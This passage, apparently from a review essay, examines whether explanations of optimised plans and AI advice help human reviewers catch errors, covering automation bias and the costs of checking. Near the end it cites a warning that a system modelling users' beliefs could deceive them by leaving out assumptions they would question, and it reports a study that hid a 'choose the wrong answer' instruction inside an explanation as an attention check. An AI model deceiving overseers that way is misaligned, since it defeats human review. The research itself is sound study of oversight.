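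Goerigk and Hartisch conclude that readable rules perform only a few percentage points worse than an unrestricted choice among the same number of routes, but that figure comes from artificial road networks. Their test on Chicago's roads, with 4,363 records of real traffic, was less encouraging. On a scale where 0 per cent is the best single fixed route and 100 per cent is the best route for each traffic situation, rules with two routes scored 12 per cent on new data, and rules with four routes scored 18 per cent. Rules that used only the day and time scored less than 3 per cent. The rules therefore achieved only a small share of the possible saving, though the extra travel time may have been modest.

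Less specific rules can perform better. Goerigk and colleagues developed rules that specify only some features of a plan, such as which parts of the city a route should pass through, and leave the details to the user. A rule for the clinics might be to fund South and one other district that fits the budget. The official would then choose between East, for a total of 90 people, and West, for 78. In a test on Chicago's road map with artificial traffic, these rules scored 0.86 on a similar scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 for rules that specified the whole route.

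The comparison makes the looser rules look better than they should, because a computer filled in the details perfectly. In another of their experiments, a rule that allowed every route got a perfect score of 1. If the details matter, somebody still has to choose them well, and a reviewer has to check that choice too.

Goerigk and colleagues also claim that readable rules let non-experts immediately see missing constraints, badly set thresholds and unintended biases. This is plausible, since an official who reads "fund South" may remember that the road there floods. But their experiments measured how well the rules performed, not whether people noticed faults in them.

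A plan may also be easier to defend if it resembles earlier ones. Aigner and colleagues add this to the objective:

minimise α × cost + (1 − α) × difference from plans used in similar situations

Here α sets how much cost matters compared with resemblance. Suppose the ministry funded North and East last year, when its budget and the applications were similar. A plan to fund East and South differs from last year's plan in two districts. If the ministry deducts more than 2 points for each difference, the plan to fund North and East scores highest, and the official can say that the ministry is doing what it did last year.

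For Chicago, Aigner and colleagues found routes that matched past routes as closely as possible and were less than 3 per cent worse than the best available. On an artificial network, routes that achieved about 90 per cent of the best possible resemblance were around 20 per cent worse. In both tests, a computer had generated the past routes by calculating the shortest routes for earlier traffic. The results therefore don't show how much worse a solution would be if it had to resemble decisions that people actually made, which might be much further from optimal.

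Precedent can also justify repeating a bad decision. Aigner and colleagues note that a roster based on past rosters could keep giving the same staff the unpopular shifts. The comparison also depends on which features are compared. They warn that a feature such as "the route leaves the starting point" would make every route look well explained. *Feature Selection for Data-driven Explainable Optimization* (2025) presents a method for choosing features of a situation so that good solutions are easy to explain. A reviewer should therefore ask whether last year was really similar or whether the features were chosen to make it look similar.

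*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) observes that some optimal solutions are easier to understand than others, and cites earlier research in which people could take longer to verify more complex explanations. When several plans tie for best, the software could return the one that is easiest to understand.

### Points and prices for housing

Agencies that house homeless people have used simple rules for years. *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey used in Los Angeles that gives each person a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. Under the recommended cut-offs, people who score 8 or more get priority for permanent housing with support, those who score 4 to 7 get a short-term rent subsidy, and those who score below 4 are eligible only for other services.

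A caseworker can apply these cut-offs in seconds, but Tang and colleagues object that the points and cut-offs don't account for how well each kind of help works or how many homes become available. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), which also covers housing based on this survey, finds that the recommended policy would assign more people to housing programmes than there are places, so even a rule that everyone understands can fail the first of the four checks.

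Azizi, Vayanos and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Fair, Efficient, and Interpretable Policies for Prioritizing Homeless Youth*, used optimisation to design better points systems and small decision trees. They had records of 10,922 young people and 3,474 homes across the United States. Communities could decide whether to follow a recommendation. After talking to them, the researchers concluded that the existing tool owed much of its success to being easy to understand.

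Under that tool, the estimated chance of being housed a year later was below 30 per cent for the most vulnerable group and above 60 per cent for a less vulnerable one. The new rules were fairer across these groups, at what Azizi and colleagues call "marginal cost to overall efficiency". They show the loss of efficiency only in charts, without a percentage. A statistical model estimates the chances, and the optimisation treats them as known, so this study depends on predictions about individuals as well as on the rule.

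The rule that guaranteed fairness exactly was a simple points system, but a computer took about ten hours to find it. A caseworker can check one person's total, but she can't tell whether different point values would have housed more people. Goerigk and Hartisch acknowledge this limit and don't claim that their procedure for finding a rule is itself interpretable.

Tang and colleagues propose a rule based on prices, like the 9 in the clinic certificate. For each kind of housing, the system estimates how much that housing would help a person and subtracts a price that reflects how scarce it is. The person then joins the queue for the option with the largest difference. Using historical records rather than a trial, Tang and colleagues estimate that this would increase exits from homelessness by 5.16 per cent, or about 500 people a year.

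Prices work less well when there are only a few large projects. At a price of 9, only the North district reaches more people than its cost would justify, yet the optimal plan leaves it out because the clinics don't fit together within the budget. This problem matters much less with thousands of people and homes, and Tang and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions their rule approaches the best possible result in the long run. A caseworker could easily check the subtraction, but not the estimate of how much someone would benefit.

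### Strategies learned by trial

Some systems produce neither a proof nor a short rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulation, and gradually favours those that lead to high scores. The resulting strategy is often a neural network, which may contain millions of numbers. It outputs an action for each situation, but no reasons that a reviewer could follow.

Suppose districts apply one at a time, and the ministry has to answer each before it sees the next. It has funded East and has 6 units left when North applies. The network recommends rejecting North to save the money for South. If only South might still apply, this is right when the chance that South applies is above about 93 per cent, because 54 × 0.93 is roughly 50. The official can work this out for two districts, but with hundreds of possible applications there are far too many sequences to list,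 and the network doesn't show her which of them influenced its recommendation.

She can still check that each action fits the budget. Developers can also simulate many years and compare the network's results with the best plans an optimiser finds afterwards, when it knows every application. No strategy can do better than these plans on average, so the gap is an upper limit on how much the network's results could improve. Part of the gap is unavoidable because nobody could have known about future applications when making the decisions.

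Developers sometimes train a small decision tree to imitate the network. The official can read the tree, but if the network still makes the decisions, the two may disagree in the unusual cases she most needs to check. If the tree makes the decisions, she can at least follow them, and developers can measure how much worse it performs. All these comparisons depend on the simulation. If the road to South never floods in the simulation, the network may perform almost perfectly there and still send money to a clinic that people can't reach for three months a year.

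## Whether explanations help people reject bad recommendations

An explanation may help an official catch a bad plan, or it may just make her happier about signing it. To find out which, researchers have to include some bad recommendations in an experiment and report the rejection rates for bad and good recommendations separately.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 plans a year, 85 sound and 15 flawed. Without explanations, she approves 75 of the sound plans and rejects 6 of the flawed ones, so 81 of her verdicts are right. The software then starts attaching persuasive explanations. She now approves 84 of the sound plans but rejects only 1 of the flawed ones, which makes 85 right verdicts. Her accuracy has improved, although she has almost stopped catching mistakes. In general:

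share of right verdicts = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of recommendations that are sound, a is the share of sound ones she approves, and r is the share of flawed ones she rejects. When most recommendations are sound, the total depends far more on a than on r. Oversight depends mainly on r, which falls from 40 per cent to 7 per cent in this example. Very few experiments with optimised plans measure r.

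### Bad advice in a restaurant kitchen

Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, had people play a computer game as a chef who must deliver several meals on time. Planning software searched for the sequence of actions that would minimise the total delay, and recommended the next action. About 15 per cent of the time, the researchers replaced the right action with one that a later meal would need, so the bad advice looked sensible. They warned players that some suggestions might be poor.

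Some players saw only the action, such as "chop the tomato". Others saw a causal chain, which listed everything the action could lead to, so they read that the tomato was for the salad, the pasta or the veggie burger. A third version gave only the subgoal, the meal the action was for at that moment, as in "chop the tomato for the salad".

The researchers recruited 105 participants online and divided them into seven groups of 15. Three groups received the unreliable advice, one for each version, so the evidence about bad advice comes from 45 people. All three groups followed good advice at similarly high rates. The group that saw subgoals avoided more of the bad advice than the other two, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two games. Causal chains did not help people avoid bad advice. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 15 people,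 and Das and colleagues give the percentages only in charts.

The subgoal probably helped because players could compare it with the time each meal was due, which the game displayed. If the soup was due first and the software recommended preparing something for the sushi, players could tell from the subgoal that the recommendation was wrong. They couldn't tell from a list of every dish that uses tomatoes, because the list would be the same whether or not it was the right time to chop one.

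The result may not hold for other systems, because the same procedure produced all the bad advice. It took an action from a later meal, and a label naming the meal is well suited to exposing that mistake. The label wouldn't have helped if the game had displayed the wrong delivery time.

People's preference for an explanation did not reliably indicate whether it was useful. In a separate test, 20 people watched clips of the game and chose which version they preferred for understanding the chef's next action. They liked subgoals best. They also clearly preferred causal chains to the action alone, even though causal chains had not helped the players reject bad advice.

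Das and colleagues then had everyone play one more game without advice. People who had previously received unreliable advice with subgoals delivered their meals with significantly less delay than people who had received only the recommended actions. They seem to have learned more about the task. Someone who understands the task may also be a better reviewer, but the experiment didn't test that. All the players were novices who spent about 40 minutes on the task.

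For the clinics, the equivalent of a causal chain would be "Fund South, because it adds to coverage", but that reason applies to every district. A subgoal would be more specific, such as "Fund South, to reach 54 people who live along the river road". An official who knows that the road floods could then see that the flooding affects the reason for funding South.

### Disappointing plans that were all correct

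In a user study of CMAoE, the method that compares a recommended plan with the best one containing a requested feature, Zehtabi and colleagues gave 207 computer science students two or three scenarios each in which the optimal plan treated them badly. In one, seven people share a storage room with 55 units of space. The student plays Tal, who cares most about his bed, which would take up 25 units, but the plan stores only his computer and his fan.

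The student rated how much they wanted to complain, from 1 to 5. The software then answered the question of why the bed was not in the plan, and the student rated their wish to complain again. Some students got the empty answer "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". Others were told only that storing the bed would decrease total utility. The full answer said that the decrease would be 13 and listed whose belongings would have to be removed. Storing the bed, worth 4, would mean removing seven items worth 17 to their owners, including Tal's own computer and fan.

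| Average desire to complain (1 to 5) | Before | After the empty answer | After the short answer | After the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage (a knapsack problem) | 4.32 | 4.11 | 3.79 | 2.97 |
| Task allocation | 3.82 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| Wedding seating | 4.42 | 4.15 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Vehicle routing | 3.89 | 3.64 | 3.29 | 2.85 |

These figures measure whether students accepted the plans, not whether they could detect errors, because every plan was optimal. Students who no longer wanted to complain were right by the model's criteria, but nobody knows whether they would have complained about a wrong plan.

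There is some reason to worry about the short answer, which contains no figure that anyone could check and which software with a faulty plan could display word for word. In task allocation, it lowered the average desire to complain by more than a point, although the statistical evidence for a difference between the answers was borderline.

The full answer gives people more to check. Suppose Tal had valued his bed at 20 and somebody had entered 4. The system would calculate that storing the bed adds 3 points in total, when it would really lose 13. The table would show the bed at 4, and Tal might well notice, since he knows what his own bed is worth to him. He would not have that knowledge about the 8 points for Ziv's fridge and table. An experiment could plant mistakes like this in half of the scenarios. A good explanation would make people complain less about the sound plans and more about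 the faulty ones, whereas one that only reassured people would reduce complaints about both.

In a second study, with 40 students and graduates, Zehtabi and colleagues compared these full answers with counterfactual explanations. After the storage scenario, the desire to complain averaged 3.05 with the full answers and 3.81 with counterfactuals, but for wedding seating the two were nearly equal. People who got the full answer about storage also agreed more strongly that it let them know how reliable the model was, averaging 3.16 compared with 2.05. But the study gave them no unreliable plans for comparison, so they had no way to test this impression.

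An official in North may also decide not to complain after reading that the plan would reach 4 fewer people if it included her district, even if the figure for South is wrong and her complaint would have improved the plan.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Two studies from 2025 report that explanations clearly improved people's performance. In both, the explanation contained a good part of the answer.

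Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Some plans came from a conventional solver and were all correct. The rest came from GPT-4o, and half of those were wrong. Each person judged two plans under each condition. For GPT-4o's plans, people judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them, a statistically significant improvement.

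But the researchers wrote these explanations, not the language model, and each one stated whether the plan was correct. One explanation was that a plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. People saw this before they decided, while in the comparison condition they had to decide first. Given that, it is a little surprising that about one verdict in eight was still wrong. At most, the result shows that people usually listen to a reliable checker. An organisation that can produce such explanations already knows which plans are wrong, and could stop them from reaching the reviewer.

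Chen and colleagues don't report results for the wrong plans separately, so the overall averages don't show how often people rejected them. People also scored 1.76 out of 2 on the conventional solver's plans, but approving every plan unread would have scored 2 there and 1 on GPT-4o's plans. In another condition, people could have GPT-4o revise its plan from a step they chose. Their trust afterwards averaged 4.45 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the basic version, while their correct verdicts fell to 1.38. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suspect that people assumed any revised plan had been corrected.

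The other study concerns Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding good settings for a machine without a formula for how it behaves. The software tries some settings, fits a statistical model to the results and uses the model to choose what to try next. For *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (2025), Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues built a simulated egg cooker with six settings. The 213 participants started from the software's recommendation, which the researchers had deliberately made slightly wrong, and had five attempts to cook each egg perfectly. After each attempt, they learned whether the egg was undercooked or overcooked.

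People cooked 29 per cent of eggs perfectly without explanations (185 of 639) and 54 per cent with them (344 of 639). Whether the explanation was a bar chart, a set of rules or a couple of sentences made no significant difference.

Each explanation listed the settings to leave alone and gave a range for the others. For the ostrich egg, the software recommended a yolk temperature of 63 degrees. The explanation suggested trying between 61 and 62, and the right value was 62. This is a strong hint about where the recommendation is wrong, and real software usually couldn't give such a hint about its own mistakes. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, because everyone cooked three eggs without explanations before cooking three with them.

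Most importantly for oversight, participants had to change at least one setting before the cooker would start, so nobody could accept a recommendation as it stood. Every recommendation also needed changing. The study therefore provides no value for a or r. Chakraborty and colleagues do show that people can use an explanation to correct advice they know to be flawed. That is useful to an engineer who can keep adjusting a machine, but a ministry can't build two clinics, see the results and then try four more times.

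### Advice about individual cases

In most experiments on explanations, an AI makes a prediction about a single case and a person decides whether to accept it. These experiments don't involve plans, but they make it easier to separate right advice from wrong.

Before 2021, several studies had found that people made better decisions when AI advice came with explanations. In most of them the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage by using AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. They did better with the AI's advice than either they or the AI did alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement.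 Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, so they rejected fewer wrong recommendations. The AI was far weaker than current systems, but the finding is about how people respond to advice, and it changed what researchers expected explanations to do.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. This gap was not significantly different when the AI explained its advice. The meta-analysis compares overall performance, so it can't rule out that explanations led people to accept more good recommendations but reject fewer bad ones, with the two effects roughly cancelling out.

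*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at how people use explanations. Participants predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, then saw the AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others saw which facts about the student had mattered most, shown as highlights in the data, a bar chart or text. The analysis covers 283 people, and the researchers had limited the AI's accuracy to 73 per cent.

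People's first answers were right 65.5 per cent of the time. Their final answers were right 72.3 per cent of the time, about what they would have scored by copying the AI every time. The researchers also counted how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their first one.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
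| Saw a text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Saw a text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Saw a bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

The texts persuaded people without AI experience almost equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. Among people with experience, bar charts were more persuasive when the AI was wrong. These subgroups are small, and Spillner and colleagues present the whole analysis as exploratory. They also replaced the AI model before testing texts and bar charts, so the type of explanation was not the only thing that changed. Still, nothing in the table suggests that explanations made people much better at telling good advice from bad.

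One reason may be that people hardly read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87 per cent of the people who saw that explanation missed the instruction. The researchers first took this to mean that participants weren't trying, but people who spent less than two seconds on their final answer were right about as often as the rest, so they seem to have got what they needed from a glance at the data. In all of these cases the AI had agreed with the person's first answer. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

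Reviewers are therefore least likely to read an explanation carefully when they have made the same mistake as the software. If the official already expects East and South to win, perhaps because she has seen the same population figures, she will probably skim the page where she could have learned about the road.

Even people who read an explanation may judge a suggestion by whether the reasons given seem acceptable. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), people predicted someone's occupation from a short biography, with an AI's suggestion and highlighted words to show what it was based on. When the highlighted words were about gender, people thought the AI less fair and overrode more of the suggestions that matched gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, people relied on the suggestions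 more, including mistaken ones that followed the stereotype. Neither kind of explanation helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. An AI can be wrong even when its inputs seem acceptable, and right when they don't, so judging the inputs is an unreliable way to judge the answer.

These overrides can still be reasonable, since an unfair basis can be a good reason to refuse a recommendation. But a reviewer who is good at spotting unfairness may miss a wrong population figure.

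A field experiment found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, who first reported it in 2024 as *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations. They had 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screen 48 proposals for improving health. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its written reasons. Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than those working alone. The written reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, such as whether an application was complete. On subjective criteria, where evaluators had less to check the reasons against, they made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation. Because subjective criteria have no agreed right answer,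 it is impossible to tell how much of that increase came from following good advice and how much from following bad advice.

### Can the reader check the answer?

Much of this evidence fits the argument in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify that the answer is correct. On their account, describing how the AI reasoned isn't enough, even if the description is accurate and easy to follow. They also argue that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation.

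A maze is an exception, because anyone can follow the route that software draws to the exit and see whether it goes through a wall. The restaurant game is similar, because a player can compare the name of the meal with the delivery times. But someone who learns that a student's grades were the main reason for a prediction still doesn't know whether that student will drop out, because the explanation can't include a result that is still in the future.

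Optimised plans fall somewhere between the two, depending on what is wrong with them. Suppose the ministry's software simply follows the value-for-money rule and recommends North and East as the "optimal" plan, reaching 86 people. It could explain that it chose North because North reaches the most people per unit of cost. This explanation is accurate and easy to understand, but it doesn't help anyone discover that a better plan exists.

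A contrastive explanation might help the official reject a bad recommendation. If she asks why South isn't in the plan, the software requires the plan to include South and searches again. It finds East and South, with 90 people. The explanation now shows a gain of 4 people instead of the expected loss, so the recommendation was not optimal. She can confirm the new total herself by adding 36 and 54.

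This depends on her asking about the right district. If she asks about West, the best plan the software can find that includes it is South and West, which reaches 78 people, 8 fewer than the recommended plan. The answer makes her more confident in a plan that is still wrong. She could ask about all four districts, but with thirty sites she could ask many reasonable questions without discovering that the plan is bad, and each answer would make it look better. A certificate of optimality would settle whether the plan is the best one, but the official would then be relying on a checking program rather than an explanation.

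A checking program can't expose wrong data, but a reviewer who knows the area might. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about planning systems, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) treat explanation as a way of bringing a person's picture of the system's model closer to the model itself. A useful explanation focuses on where the two differ. If the official believes that the road to South closes for three months, but the model has the road open all year, that difference is the most valuable thing the software could show her.

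But the software would need to know or guess what she believes. It could ask her, or list the assumptions that most affect the result. Sreedharan and colleagues also warn that a system that models people's beliefs can use that knowledge to deceive them. For example, the software could leave out an assumption that it predicts an official would question.

They also describe an alternative to explanation, which is to produce behaviour that people already expect. This makes a system easier to work with, but Spillner and colleagues' results suggest that people look more carefully when a recommendation surprises them. If the ministry's software favours plans that look familiar, officials may examine them less carefully, including the ones that contain a mistake.

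Fok and Weld's account is about correct answers, so it doesn't count against explanations that people need for other purposes, such as learning the model's goal so they can object to it.

### What checking costs

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five maze studies with 731 participants in total. When the mazes were easy, explanations didn't reduce overreliance, because people could find the exit about as quickly on their own. When the mazes were hard and the explanation was easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They also relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

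An explanation can help if checking it takes less work than doing the task. An official with a pencil can compare all the plans for four clinics in a few minutes, so an explanation of why East and South are the best choice saves her hardly any effort. For thirty sites, working out the best plan by hand is hopeless, so checking an explanation could take much less work.

But a check that is cheaper than the task may still not be worthwhile to the reviewer, because she can also just sign. Signing is nearly free. Very roughly, she has a reason to check when:

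cost of the check < chance that it finds a mistake × value to her of finding it

If 1 plan in 20 contains a mistake, and going through all the data takes her four hours and always finds it, checking is worthwhile only if she values catching a bad plan at more than 80 hours of her time. An explanation might tell her that the plan depends mainly on South reaching at least 50 people, which she can check with a half-hour phone call to the district office. The threshold would fall to 10 hours if the call also always found the mistake. But the call won't uncover an error in North's figure, so in practice the threshold is somewhat higher.

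The calculation may also explain why longer explanations sometimes don't help. In Spillner and colleagues' study, people who saw a text explanation took about four times as long over their final answer as people who saw no explanation. The text required more effort but gave them no way to verify the prediction, so it raised the left side of the inequality without raising the right. It did, however, make them more likely to change their minds.

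Better software has a similar effect. If only 1 plan in 200 contains a mistake, an official who makes the half-hour phone call for every plan spends about 100 hours for each bad plan she catches. A sensible official might decide that this isn't worth the time and stop phoning.

Mazes also differ from public decisions in who gains from a correct answer. In the experiments, the participants who did the checking also earned the bonus. The official who phones South loses half an hour of her day, while the people who benefit if she finds a mistake live in the four districts. Unless her employer gives her the time and holds her responsible for the result, even a very easy check may not be worth her time.

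## Automation bias in people who receive advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives none, instead of checking for oneself. Many reviewers stop looking for reasons against a recommendation once they have it. They don't consider whether to check, unlike an official who decides that a half-hour phone call isn't worth the time.

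Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite available information that contradicts it. The clinic official makes one if she approves East and South even though a letter about the flooded road is in the same file. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the ministry's software marks doubtful cost estimates, and this year it marks none. The official assumes the costs are sound and doesn't notice that the estimate for South leaves out staff, although she would have if she had checked the estimates herself.

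### Eighty students in a flight simulator

Research on the subject began with aircraft cockpits. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people's errors on a simulated flight with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each completed eight short flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

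| Average per student | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the computer did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The events were therefore easy to notice, and having the computer made people less likely to notice them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

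According to the 1999 abstract, students without the computer outperformed those who had it, but this was true only of the events that the computer got wrong. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap as a warning about modern cockpits. Over all 100 events, the students with the computer did better, because its correct announcements helped them more than its mistakes harmed them. An airline might reasonably accept that trade. The overall gain is less reassuring if the human is there to catch the computer's mistakes.

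On average, the students underestimated the computer: they thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can know a system is fallible and still leave the work to it.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews such experiments and explains their results through attention. It presents one model of both automation bias and complacency, which researchers had usually studied separately. Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than one should. It occurs when somebody has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for attention with the automated one. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant attention,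 while the gauges could seem to need very little as long as the computer was monitoring them.

Attention also matters when the advice is wrong and the evidence against it is available. The official may never open the letter about the road, may read it but give it less weight than the software's figure, or may look at the sentence about the floods without taking it in. A computer log showing that she opened the letter would not distinguish the last two cases from careful reading.

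Automation bias is hard to correct by telling people to be careful. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students flew the simulator, some alone and some in pairs. Telling them that they must verify the computer's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed fewer wrong instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the computer didn't announce. That seems natural, because people can check an instruction they are given, but nothing reminds them to look for an event that the computer misses.

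### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

A ministry cannot tell whether its officials have automation bias just by counting how often they approve the software's plans. If 98 per cent of the plans were right, a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of them. Even approving a wrong plan does not prove automation bias, since the official might have made the same mistake without the software.

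A better test records people's judgement before they see the advice. It then looks only at cases where the first judgement was right and the advice was wrong:

automation bias rate = correct first judgements given up for wrong advice ÷ all correct first judgements followed by wrong advice

Suppose an official receives 100 wrong recommendations and accepts 80 of them. Working alone, she would have judged 50 of the 100 cases correctly. She keeps her correct judgement in 20 of those 50 cases and abandons it in 30, a rate of 60 per cent. The other 50 wrong recommendations she accepts also count as overreliance, but she would have judged those cases wrongly without the advice.

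In Spillner and colleagues' study of predictions about university students, people switched to the AI's answer in 34 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Errors of omission can't be measured this way because there is no advice to switch to, so researchers have to compare people who have the system with people who don't, as Skitka and colleagues did.

### Pathologists who changed their minds

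Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with predictions from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

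Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum needed for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert who had originally been right switched to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. They report this as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, and note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

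The figure is smaller than the formula above would give because the researchers divided by all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right. If the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 150 cases, for instance, the same 38 changes would give a rate of 25 per cent. But the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Experts often disagree about these percentages, and someone who repeats an estimate after two weeks may cross the 25 per cent threshold by chance. The study had no comparison group for measuring how often that happens, because everyone worked first without AI and then with it.

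Another 29 changes went from wrong to right. Changes towards the AI's side of the line therefore did slightly more harm than good, although the AI reduced the experts' average error in percentage points. The AI helped only if the exact percentage matters, and not just the side of the line.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far experts moved towards the AI's figure:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

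If the official first thinks that a clinic in South would reach 40 people, the software predicts 54 and she settles on 47, the weight is 7 ÷ 14, or 0.5. The pathologists averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1. The researchers call this a moderate anchoring effect, meaning that the AI's number pulled the experts' estimates towards it. But they cite research suggesting that it is generally rational to move about halfway towards advice that is honest and independent of one's own estimate, so an average near 0.5 is not worrying in itself. It is more worrying that the experts also moved towards the AI's number when it was inaccurate, although by less.

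None of these methods transfers easily to optimised plans. A pathologist can estimate a percentage before seeing the AI's estimate, but an official responsible for thirty sites usually has no plan of her own to compare with the software's. A researcher could instead ask her beforehand what she knows about each site, then check whether she still mentions a problem she reported, such as a flooded road, after reading that the plan is optimal.

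### When giving up a correct judgement is sensible

Even a sensible reviewer will sometimes drop a correct judgement for wrong advice. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review article on the psychology of oversight, gives the example of software that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly and doctors who diagnose 80 per cent correctly. Suppose that there are only two possible diagnoses, and that the software's errors are unrelated to the doctors'. Out of 100 patients:

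- In 18 cases, the software is right and the doctor is wrong.
- In 8 cases, the doctor is right and the software is wrong.

When the doctor and the software disagree, the software is therefore right about 69 per cent of the time. A doctor who knows nothing else should follow it, which will raise her correct diagnoses from 80 to 90 patients in 100. She will also give up a correct diagnosis for 8 patients in 100. This is close to the 7 per cent among the pathologists, and it results entirely from a policy that makes her more accurate.

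So the rate alone can't show that people are behaving unreasonably. The simulator experiment provides stronger evidence because the students knew their gauges were always right, so they had no good reason to follow an instruction that contradicted the gauges. The clinic official is in a similar position with the road. She should defer to the software on which affordable pair has the highest total, since it will rarely be wrong about that. But if the software has no information about floods, its recommendation gives her no reason to doubt what she knows about them.

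### When overriding makes things worse

A reviewer can be fairly good at spotting wrong advice and still increase the number of errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right, and reviewers override 5 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones.

| | 900 right recommendations | 100 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accept | 855, still right | 80, still wrong |
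| Reviewers override | 45, now wrong | 20, now right |

Without review, there would be 100 errors. With review, there are 125, because reviewers accept 80 of the wrong recommendations and reject 45 of the right ones. They are four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one, so they have some ability to tell the difference, but there are nine times as many right recommendations for them to reject by mistake.

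As before, p is the share of recommendations that are right and r the share of wrong ones that reviewers override. Let f be the share of right ones they override. Review corrects (1 − p) × r of all recommendations and spoils p × f, so it reduces errors only when:

r ÷ f > p ÷ (1 − p)

If 90 per cent of recommendations are right, reviewers must reject wrong advice at more than nine times the rate they reject right advice to make fewer mistakes than they would by accepting everything. If 99 per cent are right, the rate must be more than 99 times as high. The reviewer in the earlier example, who caught 6 of 15 flawed plans, would also have made fewer mistakes by signing everything.

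The formula assumes that overriding wrong advice always leads to the right decision. This may overstate how well reviewers of optimised plans do, because they have to find a better plan as well as reject a bad one. The formula also assumes that all errors are equally serious, which may understate the value of their review. Needlessly replacing East and South with North and East means reaching 4 fewer people. But if floods reduce South's figure to 40, keeping East and South means reaching 10 fewer people than switching to North and East. If every case had these stakes, the 20 good overrides would gain 200 people and the 45 bad ones would lose 180. The review would then be worth having, even though it raises the number of errors.

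### An experiment that counted both kinds of mistake

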